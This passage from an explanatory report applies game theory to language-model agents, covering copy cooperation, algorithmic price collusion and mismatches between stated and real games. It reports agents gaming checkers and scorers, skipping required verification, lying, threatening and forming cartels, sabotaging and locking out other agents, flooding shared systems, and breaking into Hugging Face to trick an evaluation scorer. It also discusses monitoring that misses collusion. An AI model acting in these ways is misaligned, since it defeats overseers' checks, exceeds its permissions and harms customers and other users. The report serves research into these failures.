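"Cooperation instead of Nash" therefore describes a departure from the single-round equilibrium. The actual game had ten rounds, so players never cooperate in an exact equilibrium, as in the 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperating until someone cheats is again an approximate equilibrium, since cheating in the last round gains only 3.5, or 0.35 per round on a payoff of 28.

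The findings about language and personality don't refute the theorem either, because it doesn't specify which equilibrium agents will reach or how many rounds they need. This also limits its practical value, since by the folk theorem the possible equilibria range from cooperation to exploitation. A counterexample would be a long game that meets the theorem's assumptions but in which an agent keeps missing a profitable change of policy. To look for one, researchers could freeze one agent's policy and search for a better reply to it. Kang's scores compare actions with an equilibrium path, so they don't show how the agents would react to a deviation.

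### Copies of one model

In most of these experiments, a model plays against itself. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its own policy while the others' policies stay fixed, but two copies of a model with the same prompt tend to choose alike. Two players who each cooperate 70% of the time will both cooperate in 49% of cases if they choose independently, but in 70% if they always make the same choice. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, the share of best outcomes fell by 6 percentage points on average, mostly at the expense of the more cooperative models.

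In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and 11 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They told each model that the other players were running the same model as it was. Each copy had to maximise its own reward in a single round without communication. The study covers about 53,000 games, with 12 to 30 trials of each two-player game. The action labels were rotated so that a habit of choosing the first option wouldn't look like coordination. Scores range from −1 for the lowest total payoff to 1 for the highest, and 0 is the total in the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium (one in which both players use the same policy).

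Gemini scored 1 in five of the seven kinds of two-player game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four kinds, but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the other three, which included the Prisoner's Dilemma. Most open models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In games where the players gain by choosing different actions, several open models scored below −0.5. The researchers tested only the open models in team games, because of the cost. When players had three actions, nearly all of these models scored below 0 in nearly every kind of team game.

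A score above 0 doesn't always mean that the copies have deviated from Nash equilibrium. Two agents that both adopt the better data format are in a Nash equilibrium and score 1. In the server game, the equilibrium in which one agent yields and the other dares would score slightly below 0. The Prisoner's Dilemma is clearer, since any score above 0 requires some cooperation. But the study reports no condition without the notice about copies, so the notice may have had no effect. In the Cat & Dog game of Hayler and colleagues, a similar notice generally didn't help.

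In 1983, Douglas Hofstadter argued that players who know they reason identically should expect to reach the same answer, and should therefore choose the action that is best if everyone chooses it. He called this *superrationality*. Suppose an agent in the cache game believes that its counterpart will make the same choice with probability $s$. If it treats its own choice as evidence about the other's, it expects $3s$ from cooperating and $5(1-s)+s = 5-4s$ from defecting. Cooperation is better if $s$ is above 5/7, or about 0.71.

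Critics reply that the agent's choice doesn't cause its copy's choice, and that defecting earns 1 or 2 more whatever the copy does. Philosophers still disagree about which calculation is rational. The model's developer avoids the dispute, because changing the model changes both copies, and mutual cooperation earns each copy 3 instead of the 1 it gets from mutual defection.

In a correlated equilibrium, no agent can gain by being the only one to disobey its signal. Copies can make the same choices without being in such an equilibrium. Suppose that half the time both copies are told to cooperate, and the other half both are told to defect. If they obey, their actions are perfectly correlated, but a copy told to cooperate could earn 5 instead of 3 by defecting while the other cooperates.

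Similarity can also hurt when two copies need to choose different actions. If they have the same policy and draw their actions independently, they do so with probability $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the first of two actions. This is at most one half, and 0 if the policy is deterministic. To do better, the copies need something that tells them apart. Sinishaw and colleagues queried them as player 1 and player 2, which may explain why the two larger models did much better at choosing differently, although the paper also states that the copies had no player index.

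Oesterheld and colleagues turned similarity into a formal equilibrium concept in *Similarity-Based Cooperative Equilibrium* (2023). Each principal submits a policy, and the policies observe a single number that measures how different they are, so they can cooperate if it is low. For example, suppose two companies submit the same policy for the cache game, which cooperates unless a test flags a difference. If one company submits a defecting policy instead, the test flags it with probability $q$. That company then earns $5(1-q)+q = 5-4q$ on average, so cooperation is stable if $q$ is at least one half. This is a Nash equilibrium between companies that choose policies independently, so it doesn't depend on superrational reasoning. It resembles program equilibrium, but each policy has much less information about the other. The paper also reports that agents learned to cooperate in this setting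 with simple training methods.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) instead starts from an agent's uncertainty about itself. Its agents predict their own future actions as well as what they will observe. If such an agent thinks that others may be running a similar algorithm, it can treat its own actions as evidence about theirs. The paper shows that this can lead to forms of cooperation that agents who model themselves as separate from their environment can't reach. The results concern idealised Bayesian agents, and whether language models reason this way is an empirical question.

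### What a departure from equilibrium can mean

A model that cooperates in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma may have made a mistake, or training may have given it a preference for cooperation. It may also have perceived a different game, or imitated what people write about such games. These explanations predict different behaviour after deployment, and fairly simple changes to an experiment can help distinguish them.

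| Explanation | Change to the experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | State the other player's action and ask for the highest-paying reply | The model often gives a wrong reply, and more time to reason helps |
| Preference for cooperation | Vary what cooperating costs the model and whether anyone benefits from it | The model pays a cost to help others, even in a known last round |
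| Different perceived game | Ask the model for the payoffs and correct any mistakes | Its choice changes after the correction |
| Imitation | Change one payoff so that the familiar answer is wrong | It still gives the familiar answer |
| Reasoning about a copy | Change only the description of the counterpart | It cooperates more with a copy |

Errors probably don't explain most of the cooperation in Cobben and colleagues' stories, because the models often defected when they saw only the payoffs. But that defection could be imitation too, since textbooks also give defection as the answer. To test this, researchers could lower the reward for defecting against a cooperator in the cache game from 5 to 2. Mutual cooperation would then be a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that defected alone would drop from 3 to 2. A model that still defects because the table looks like a Prisoner's Dilemma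 isn't working from the payoffs.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma used by Huynh and colleagues, the numbers are penalties, which the agents should minimise. If a model takes them for rewards, the action that the researchers count as cooperation becomes the dominant one, so a perfectly selfish model that misread the table would appear fully cooperative. Huynh and colleagues suspect that Claude 3.5 Haiku did maximise penalties in one condition.

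### Equilibrium over prompts

If a model's behaviour depends on its prompt, a principal can improve its result by choosing a different prompt. In 2025, Quanyan Zhu proposed to define equilibrium at this level. In his *LLM-Nash* framework, the players choose prompts, and the model turns each prompt into an action. Let $M(p_i)$ be the distribution of actions that the model produces from prompt $p_i$. A pair of prompts $(p_1^*, p_2^*)$ is an equilibrium if, for every other prompt $p_1$ available to player 1,

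$$u_1\bigl(M(p_1^*), M(p_2^*)\bigr) \;\ge\; u_1\bigl(M(p_1), M(p_2^*)\bigr),$$

and the same holds for player 2. The model itself doesn't have to maximise anything.

Suppose two companies use the same model in the cache game. A prompt that tells a story makes it cooperate 90% of the time, and a bare payoff table makes it cooperate 10% of the time. If the two agents' choices are independent, the companies earn these averages:

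| | Company 2 uses the story | Company 2 uses the table |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 uses the story | 2.89, 2.89 | 0.41, 4.41 |
| Company 1 uses the table | 4.41, 0.41 | 1.29, 1.29 |

The choice of prompt is also a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the only equilibrium is for both companies to use the table. A cooperative score under one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how agents will behave once their principals can choose the wording. The companies would keep their expected payoff of 2.89 if the model cooperated 90% of the time whatever the prompt, but only if neither could switch to another model. In the Prisoner's Dilemmas that Cobben and colleagues studied, the rate of mutual cooperation ranged from 2% to 98% depending on the model.

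## Why do pricing agents settle above the competitive price?

A company that delegates its pricing to a language model chooses the prompt, but its customers pay the resulting price. Economists can predict precisely what competing sellers should charge in a single round, which gives researchers a benchmark for trained agents. In many experiments, agents charge more than this. There are also signs of this outside the laboratory. Assad and colleagues reported in 2024 that in German markets with two petrol stations, margins rose after both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

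The cause matters for regulators because learning algorithms can reach high prices without a secret deal between sellers. US law has relied on banning such deals for over a century, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025).

### The pricing game

In a *Bertrand game*, $n$ sellers set their prices at the same time and customers then choose where to buy. In the simplest version, the products are identical, every seller has the same costs, and the cheapest seller gets all the customers. No shared price noticeably above cost is a Nash equilibrium, because any seller could take the whole market by charging slightly less. The one-round Nash price therefore equals cost, and nobody makes a profit. A monopolist would charge the price that maximises total profit, $\Pi$.

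Repetition can make the monopoly price stable. Suppose all sellers charge it and earn $\Pi/n$ each, until someone undercuts, after which they all charge cost for ever. A seller that undercuts slightly earns almost $\Pi$ once and nothing afterwards. With discount factor $\delta$, it does at least as well by keeping to the monopoly price when

$$\frac{\Pi/n}{1-\delta} \ge \Pi, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \delta \ge 1 - \frac1n.$$

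The threshold is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten. The same condition applies to every price between cost and the monopoly price, so the theory doesn't predict which of these prices patient sellers will charge, as the folk theorem suggests.

Most experiments use products that differ slightly, so that a cheaper seller attracts more customers but not all of them. Seller $i$ sells

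$$q_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{1 + \sum_j e^{(2-p_j)/0.25}}$$

at price $p_i$ and earns $(p_i - 1)\,q_i$. With two sellers, the main prices are:

| Situation | Price | Profit per round |
|---|---|---|
| One-round Nash equilibrium | 1.47 | 0.223 each |
| Monopoly price | 1.92 | 0.338 each |
| Best price for one seller while the other charges 1.92 | 1.66 | 0.412 for the seller that undercuts |

An agent that undercuts the monopoly price gains 0.074 in profit once, then loses 0.115 per round if prices return permanently to the Nash level. The threat of that return sustains the monopoly price if the discount factor $\delta$ is at least about 0.39. The experiments below test whether agents learn such threats.

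### Sellers that learn by trial and error

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues let two agents play this game with 15 possible prices and $\delta = 0.95$. The agents used *Q-learning*. Each kept a table with a row for every pair of prices the sellers could have charged in the last round and a column for every price it could charge next, which makes $225 \times 15 = 3{,}375$ entries. The entry $Q(s,a)$ estimates the agent's total discounted profit if it charges $a$ after the prices $s$. When the agent earns profit $\pi$ and the new pair of prices is $s'$, it updates that one entry:

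$$Q(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\bigl[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\bigr].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The agent usually charges the price with the highest entry in its current row, but sometimes charges a random price, with a probability that shrinks towards zero during training.

The pricing agents that Calvano and colleagues studied couldn't communicate, yet they gained about 85% of the extra profit that monopoly pricing would have brought them. When the researchers forced one agent to undercut for a single round, the other cut its price too, and both later returned to the high price. The researchers interpreted this as a scheme of reward and punishment. They also reported that in about half of their runs, the agents reached a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, judged by their behaviour in normal play.

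High prices can persist with more sellers. The review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) describes later work by Hettich with agents that use a neural network instead of a table. Their profits fell quickly as he added sellers but stayed slightly above the competitive level even with ten. When one of these agents met a slower Q-learning agent, it exploited that agent instead of colluding with it.

### Punishment or unfinished learning?

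Abada and Lambin objected that high prices may arise because agents explore too little. An agent learns what undercutting earns only by trying it, but early in training its rival sets many prices at random, so early trials reveal little about how the rival will react later. Once exploration stops, an agent that hasn't found a profitable way to undercut will never find one. For any number of sellers and any finite list of prices, *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which high prices persist after exploration ends, and a lower bound on the probability that they emerge.

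Other results support this explanation. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which Q-learning agents that explored enough did not collude. Asker and colleagues found that short-sighted agents reach competitive prices if they update their estimates for every price in each round, including prices they didn't charge.

*Artificial Collusion*, by den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, showed that the price can fall and recover after a forced cut even when the agents' policies aren't in equilibrium. This pattern therefore isn't enough to establish an equilibrium. Researchers have to check every way an agent could deviate, as the paper did for a game with two prices.

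*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) made the check for 15 prices, training 1,024 pairs of agents and freezing the resulting policies. The original pattern reappeared. After a forced cut, the rival lowered its price in 99% of pairs, and the cut lost money overall in 92%. Because a frozen rival is a fixed table, it was also possible to calculate an agent's exact best response to it. Switching to that response raised an agent's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Only one pair was in Nash equilibrium, with both agents already best-responding to each other.

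A longer pricing plan can be profitable even when a single price cut loses money, because the plan can exploit the rival's reaction. This may also explain the equilibria that Calvano and colleagues reported. As Lopes de Moraes and De Losso understand it, the check in that earlier work changed one price at a time, and only in situations that arise in normal play. A policy is a best response if no single change helps in any situation, but a check limited to normal play can miss a plan that starts with a small loss and leads to a more profitable situation.

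Their other tests are less decisive. A forced price *rise* also led the rival to cut its price in 94% of pairs, as Epivent and Lambin had already observed, but a rule that punishes every departure from an agreed price would produce the same response. In 89% of pairs, play ended in the same pattern from all 225 possible starting points, so their prices would recover after any disturbance.

The researchers also paired frozen agents from different training runs. The average price fell from 0.67 to 0.13, on a scale where 0 is the Nash price and 1 is the monopoly price. Calvano and colleagues had run a similar test with agents that kept learning, whose profits fell sharply at first, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds.

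Longer training brings the agents closer to equilibrium. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs of agents until their policies stopped changing, as in the original experiment, the average gain from best-responding was 10.4%. That gain is still far from an exact equilibrium, though five pairs is a small sample.

### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) argues that prices can stay high even when sellers make no threats and don't overlook profitable prices, because a company that deploys an algorithm commits itself to that algorithm's behaviour.

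A seller can keep prices above the competitive level without threatening its rival. Suppose production is free and customers buy the cheaper product at any price up to 1.00. Seller 1 deploys a learner with low external regret. Seller 2 then charges either 1.00 or 0.49, each with probability 1/2, regardless of what happened before, so its prices contain no threat. If the learner charges 0.99, it gets all the customers half the time and earns 0.495 on average. Charging 0.48 would always get them but earn only 0.48, and no other fixed price earns more than 0.99 does. The learner therefore ends up charging close to 0.99 in most rounds. Customers pay an average of about 0.74, although the one-round Nash price is close to 0, and Seller 2 earns about 0.245, instead of almost nothing under full competition.

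When both sellers learn, the outcome depends on the kind of regret they minimise. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) considers identical products and a finite list of prices. In every correlated equilibrium of this game, a seller earns at most the profit margin of a single price step. Two agents with low swap regret must therefore end up near the competitive price. But some coarse correlated equilibria have high prices, so low external regret doesn't guarantee this.

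Bichler and colleagues also simulated all pairings of seven standard learning methods for 10 million rounds. Of the 21 pairings without the UCB method, 20 reached competitive prices. UCB chooses the price with the highest optimistic profit estimate, and two UCB agents kept prices near the maximum. If two copies of such a rule test the same prices in the same rounds, neither observes what it would earn by undercutting alone. Banchio and Mantegazza describe a similar process, *spontaneous coupling*, in which correlated errors in two learners' estimates keep prices high without any punishment.

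### Language models as sellers

Q-learning agents need a long and costly training period in the market where they will work, but language models don't. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, last updated August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two GPT-4 agents set prices in the market that Calvano and colleagues used. In each round, an agent saw its cost, up to 100 rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in the previous round. It wasn't given the demand formula or told that its competitor was an AI system.

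The experiment compared two prompts, with 21 runs of 300 rounds each. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit, and neither mentioned collusion. P1 added that the agent should not undermine profitability. P2 encouraged riskier experiments and noted that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Under P2, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds, above the Nash price of 1.47. Under P1, they were substantially higher, sometimes above the monopoly price. When asked, agents given P1 also said that lower prices sell more, so a lack of this information doesn't explain the difference.

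The result also appears in a newer model. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 agents given P1 charged an average of 1.79 and earned about 43% of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing.

Fish and colleagues traced part of the effect to the agents' notes about price wars. They reset finished runs to an early round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it set its price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average. Replacing the notes with a sentence about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. An agent's notes about price wars therefore affect its prices, although the replacement also erased its other notes.

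The evidence that the agents punish price cuts is weaker. In the later rounds under P1, when one agent's price was 0.10 lower than usual, the other's next price was on average 0.01 lower. Fish and colleagues describe this as consistent with reward and punishment, but punishment at that rate would not deter undercutting. An agent that cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66 for one round would gain 0.074 and lose only about 0.03 in total from the other agent's slightly lower prices afterwards. Agents may react more strongly to a large cut than to ordinary price movements, so a forced cut would be a better test.

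The effect of patience is also uncertain. A threat of future punishment should deter an impatient seller less. Consistent with this, *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that pairs of patient agents sustain high prices and that differences between agents weaken collusion. But when Fish and colleagues added to P2 an instruction to prefer earlier profits, the average price hardly changed and the agents mentioned price wars more often in their notes.

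### Different models in the same market

Competing companies may use models from different developers. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this case with four sellers and inexpensive models from four providers, all with reasoning switched off or set to a minimum. Lee ran each of 11 model combinations 20 times, with 200 rounds per run.

When all four sellers used the same model, Claude agents gained 79% of the extra monopoly profit, Gemini agents 72% and DeepSeek agents 24%. GPT agents gained none because they raised prices above the monopoly level and lost customers.

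Mixing models did not generally lower the sellers' joint profits. Only markets with one seller from each provider earned significantly less than the average single-model market. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than the single-model markets of the models in them, because Gemini started with the highest price and kept it high. Lee notes that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found a similar result in the Cournot experiment with enforced sanctions, where pairs of different models colluded about as much as identical pairs.

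In mixed markets, DeepSeek agents earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini raised the price, but the other sellers charged a few cents less, and Gemini cut its price only about one time in five when a seller newly undercut it. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* describes a similar pattern in pairs of agents that differ only in model size, where the larger model sets a high price and the smaller one follows.

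Prices also depend on how a company connects its model to the market. Bichler and colleagues found that models can sustain high prices, even when selling identical products, if they see the full price history and choose a new price every round. Models that saw only a summary of their own profits, and chose a set of price probabilities every 25 rounds, moved towards the competitive price when they played each other. When the researchers paired agents with different setups, one agent sometimes set a high price and the other repeatedly undercut it, but both prices stayed above cost.

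Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes markets of three to eight agents with equal costs, each maximising its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. Without direct communication, they matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board, which Anthropic also calls collusion. But sellers with equal costs also charge the same price in a competitive equilibrium. To tell collusion from competition, we would need to know how far the prices were above cost, which Anthropic does not report.

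### Monitoring and countermeasures

A regulator who reads what pricing agents write before they choose a price may still miss collusion. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared the causes that nine language models mentioned in their reasoning with statistical patterns in their prices. In markets with three sellers, GPT-5's stated reasoning matched its behaviour best, but it still charged more than the Nash price. An agent can truthfully write that it is keeping its price because its rivals kept theirs, without mentioning any plan to collude.

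The test with three sellers is not very demanding, since it records only which rivals an agent mentions and which rivals' past prices help predict the agent's own. The most collusive model also reported its cooperative intentions accurately, so a monitor looking for such intentions might have caught it. The study does not support its subtitle's claim that monitoring "cannot detect" collusion, though it does show that honest reasoning can accompany high prices.

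*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested three countermeasures on DeepSeek-V3.1 agents in the two-seller market. Without the countermeasures, 76% of runs with P1 and 29% of runs with P2 ended above the Nash price.

| Countermeasure | Result |
|---|---|
| A warning in the prompt | Prices fell but some stayed above the Nash price |
| Expected damages subtracted from profits | P1 prices fell close to the Nash price |
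| An additional seller with random prices | Prices fell below the Nash price for that market |

The damages grow with the overcharge, so a seller can reduce them by lowering its price. A fixed fine is the same however large the overcharge, so it gives a seller that continues to collude no reason to charge less. The extra seller had the strongest effect, but prices below the Nash price are not an equilibrium either, and a real company would have little reason to set prices at random.

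### What each explanation predicts

Threats, unfinished learning and the shared tendencies of similar models can all produce the same high prices. Each explanation predicts a different outcome when an agent cuts its price or faces a new rival.

| Explanation | An agent cuts its price | A new rival replaces one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | The other agent punishes it enough that no plan of cuts pays | The remaining agent still punishes cuts, and prices stay high if both accept the same price |
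| Unfinished learning | Some plan of cuts pays, and an agent that explores enough will find it | Prices fall, at least until the new pair has learned together |
| Shared habits | The other agent matches the cut or ignores it out of habit, whether or not this deters cuts | Prices stay high with a copy of the old rival but may change with a different model |

For Q-learning agents, the evidence favours the explanation that prices stay above the competitive level because the agents haven't finished learning. Prices collapse when agents meet new rivals, and nearly every pair overlooks a profitable plan of price cuts. The overlooked cuts are stronger evidence than the collapse, because even agents with credible threats could fail to keep prices high with a new rival if each expected a different price and punished the other for not charging it.

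Language models aren't trained together, so learning specific to one pair can't explain their high prices. The models don't need to be similar either, because prices stayed high in many of Lee's mixed markets. The habits of individual models, such as Gemini's high opening price, explain those results better. Concern about price wars also keeps prices up, even though the agents' actual reactions seem too weak to justify it.

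Some of these language-model agents may still be in an equilibrium of the repeated game. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso could calculate exact best responses because their agents reacted only to the last pair of prices. A language model may react to 100 rounds of history and its own notes, so researchers would have to train an opponent to search for a profitable plan of price cuts. As with the Go programs, finding such a plan would disprove equilibrium, but a failed search would leave the question open.

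## What happens when the stated game is not the one the agents are in?

In the pricing experiments, the researchers wrote the demand formula themselves, so they could calculate the equilibrium and compare it with what the agents charged. Nobody has such a formula for agents that share a codebase or check each other's work. A developer who wants to predict their behaviour has to guess the players, the actions and the payoffs, and the guess can be wrong in several ways:

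- The agents pursue something other than the payoffs in the model.
- They can take actions that the model leaves out.
- They misjudge who else is there and what the others want.
- They act as a group, although the model lets only one agent change its policy at a time.
- They keep doing what an earlier game rewarded after the payoffs have changed.

Experiments and incidents from 2026 provide examples of all five.

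### A score that contradicts the rule

*Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) studies pairs of language-model agents that check each other's work. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up. In each of ten episodes, both agents complete a task, exchange messages, and then accept or reject the other's work. An agent may accept only after reading the other's complete log. But each agent can send only about 1,000 characters per episode, and a typical log has 3,000 to 17,000, so agents that follow the rule can only reject.

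Both agents receive 10 points for each verdict that matches whether the work was correct. If the other agent's work is correct with probability $p$, accepting it unread earns $10p$ on average and rejecting it unread earns $10(1-p)$. In the experiments by Luo and colleagues, $p$ was about 0.87, so the score favoured accepting, which earned about 8.7 points on average, compared with 1.3 for rejecting.

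Across ten models, the agents began to accept each other's work without the log in 93.6% of runs. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, in its report on the study, *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują*, says that agents openly agreed to do this in 90% of runs with Gemini 3.7 Flash, while Claude Opus 4.6 agents usually reached the same conclusion without discussing it.

Shi and colleagues call this collusion, but it differs from collusion between sellers. A seller that keeps its price high needs its rival to do the same for the strategy to pay off. Here, an agent earns more by accepting, whatever the other does, so mutual acceptance is the ordinary Nash equilibrium of the game that the score defines. An operator who assumed that following the rule was in the agents' interest was mistaken about their payoffs.

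The score doesn't fully explain the agents' behaviour. Rzeczpospolita reports that when the researchers rewarded acceptance whether or not the work was correct, collusion between Gemini 3.7 Flash agents fell from 72% to zero. An agent that only maximised its score would have accepted every time. The newspaper interprets this to mean that these agents broke the rule only when they could justify it by the larger goal of judging the work correctly.

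Adding a penalty for accepting faulty work is an obvious remedy. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and accepting faulty work costs a further $\lambda$. Luo and colleagues show that accepting without the log still pays whenever

$$\lambda < \frac{4p-2}{1-p}.$$

The penalty must therefore be at least 11.4 for $p = 0.87$ and 36 for $p = 0.95$. This minimum rises as the agents get better at their tasks.

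Luo and colleagues instead trained Qwen3.6-27B with a reward that depends on the evidence. Without the log, accepting earns −1 and rejecting earns 0. With the log, a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one −1. On ten task sequences held out of training, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65.0% to 1.0%. Once a complete log had arrived, the model accepted about as often as it did before training, so it hadn't simply learned to reject.

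The trained agents still saw the original score, and by that score most of their rejections were wrong. A payoff table based on it would predict the untrained agents' behaviour fairly well but get the trained agents' behaviour almost entirely wrong.

Training can also shift behaviour in the other direction. Will Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how Claude models lied, threatened rivals and formed cartels in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training meant to make the models resist hostile agents. When it left that training out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

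### Actions that the designers left out

In another 2026 study, Google DeepMind had 100 Gemini 3.1 Pro agents try to prove 71 mathematical statements. The agents could post on a public board, message each other and read every accepted proof in a shared library. Their instructions said that the system would detect any attempt to bypass the proof checker and give it no credit.

After 57 minutes, the agents had properly solved 37 problems. Then one of them found a way to make the checker accept unproved statements. The library published submissions automatically, other agents copied the method, and within half an hour all 34 remaining problems counted as solved.

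The instructions described a game in which cheating earned nothing, but in the game the agents were actually in, it earned full credit, and the first accepted submission closed a problem for everyone else. An agent that cares only about credit will cheat if it is more likely to get away with cheating than to finish an honest proof in time. Each accepted cheat made cheating look more likely to succeed to the agents that saw it, and each problem closed by a cheat made them less likely to finish an honest proof in time. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* quotes one agent's conclusion that the threat in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff".

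Not all the agents followed this incentive. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, gives the breakdown:

| What the agents did | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Used the method | 9% |
| Refused at first, then used it | 5% |
| Refused and reported it or warned others | 24% |
| Never noticed it | 62% |

Of the 38 agents that knew about the method, 24 refused to use it. They ran on the same model as the agents that cheated, and they lost credit by refusing. A game-theoretic model that assumes every agent maximises credit would not account for these refusals, and neither would one that assumes every agent follows its instructions.

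The objectors could not stop the cheating. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) explains that they could warn others and file reports but could not remove false proofs or reopen problems, and that nobody was reading the reports during the run. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs. However, this was a case study rather than a controlled comparison, so we can't tell from it how much of the cheating was due to the race for credit.

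A stated game can leave out an action as simple as sending requests more often. Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no way to coordinate. The agents wrote background programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. A designer who modeled each agent's choice as submitting a job now or waiting would leave out these repeated requests.

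This could well be an equilibrium of the real game. If the other agents flood the queue, an agent that holds back probably gets even fewer jobs through. Researchers could test this by slowing down one agent and counting how many of its jobs get through, but Anthropic doesn't report such a test.

### Mistaking a colleague for an attacker

In a third experiment, Anthropic put three copies of a Claude model on separate machines and told each to rewrite the same Python program on a shared server in a different programming language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

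Each agent's instructions described a job for one agent, so according to them it wasn't in a game. When its work kept disappearing, it had to figure out who was responsible and why. All the models quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and disguised their own code as another agent's.

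The models differed mainly in how these conflicts ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent locked the others out or the conflict never ended. In successful truces, the agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. They often apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a human to decide. Greater capability didn't always mean less conflict, because agents running the Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace.

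The misreading can't be the whole cause, since the three instructions were incompatible. Anthropic doesn't report a condition in which the agents knew from the start what the others had been told to do. If sabotage were much rarer in that condition, the false belief would be the main problem, but if it were just as common, the agents would be fighting over the goal.

A truce may not be what the principals wanted either. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best. One agent, whose language was Rust, looked for criteria that would seem neutral to the others but probably favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their instructions.

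### Agents that move together

Copies of one model can act as a group simply by making the same choices. When 30 of Anthropic's agents started building a game at the same moment, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, copies that could talk to each other all defected at the same time.

Agents can also form a group deliberately. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found in the agents' records. About 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from each other used an unauthorised message board to share ways of cheating, and about 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn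 how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. They also wrongly believed that the scorer would fail them if they had obviously cheated.

The incident shows that a model of isolated agents, each working on its own task, can fail badly, because it would have left out the message board, the group and the false belief. The incident is not unique, since The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results.

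The incident can't show whether the agents were in equilibrium, because nobody knows exactly what payoffs they were pursuing or has measured what an agent would have gained by staying out. Some agents ended their own runs early to collect information for the others, which is hard to explain if each cared only about its own score. Anderson reports OpenAI's view that training agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more willing to defer to other agents. He also points out that an agent probably found the message board only if it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the figure of 700 is a poor guide to how easily an ordinary agent would join in.

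### Collusion that outlasts its reward

If agents best-respond to their payoffs, an operator can change their behaviour by changing the payoffs. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested this on a shorter version of Shi and colleagues' checking game. For each of three models, the study saved 15 pairs of agents when both agents had accepted each other's unread work for the second time. It then restarted every saved pair under different conditions. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

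| Condition after the restart | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| The reward stops, and a notice says so | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Accepting without the log costs 10 points, with no explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| The reward stops, and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

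Once the reward stops, neither verdict earns anything, so the payoffs give the agents no reason to break the rule. Pairs that had never received a reward never broke it, so the agents that kept accepting were acting on their history. Even part of that history was usually enough to sustain collusion. Cahyono deleted one of three parts (the chat, the private notes or the reasons for past verdicts), and collusion ended in only one of the nine combinations of model and deleted part.

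The penalty is a weaker test than it appears, because accepting correct work normally earns 10 points and so earns 0 with the penalty, the same as rejecting it. The agents could see a difference between the two only when the other agent's work was faulty, which was rare. A larger penalty might have worked better.

The agents' verdicts changed with the rules and the available evidence, so they weren't just repeating earlier ones. When Cahyono changed the rule to allow verdicts based on a summary, nearly all the agents that had mostly rejected until then accepted at once. In another test, longer messages let agents that had been colluding read the complete logs, and they accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. Cahyono's explanation is that the agents had come to believe a summary was sufficient evidence.

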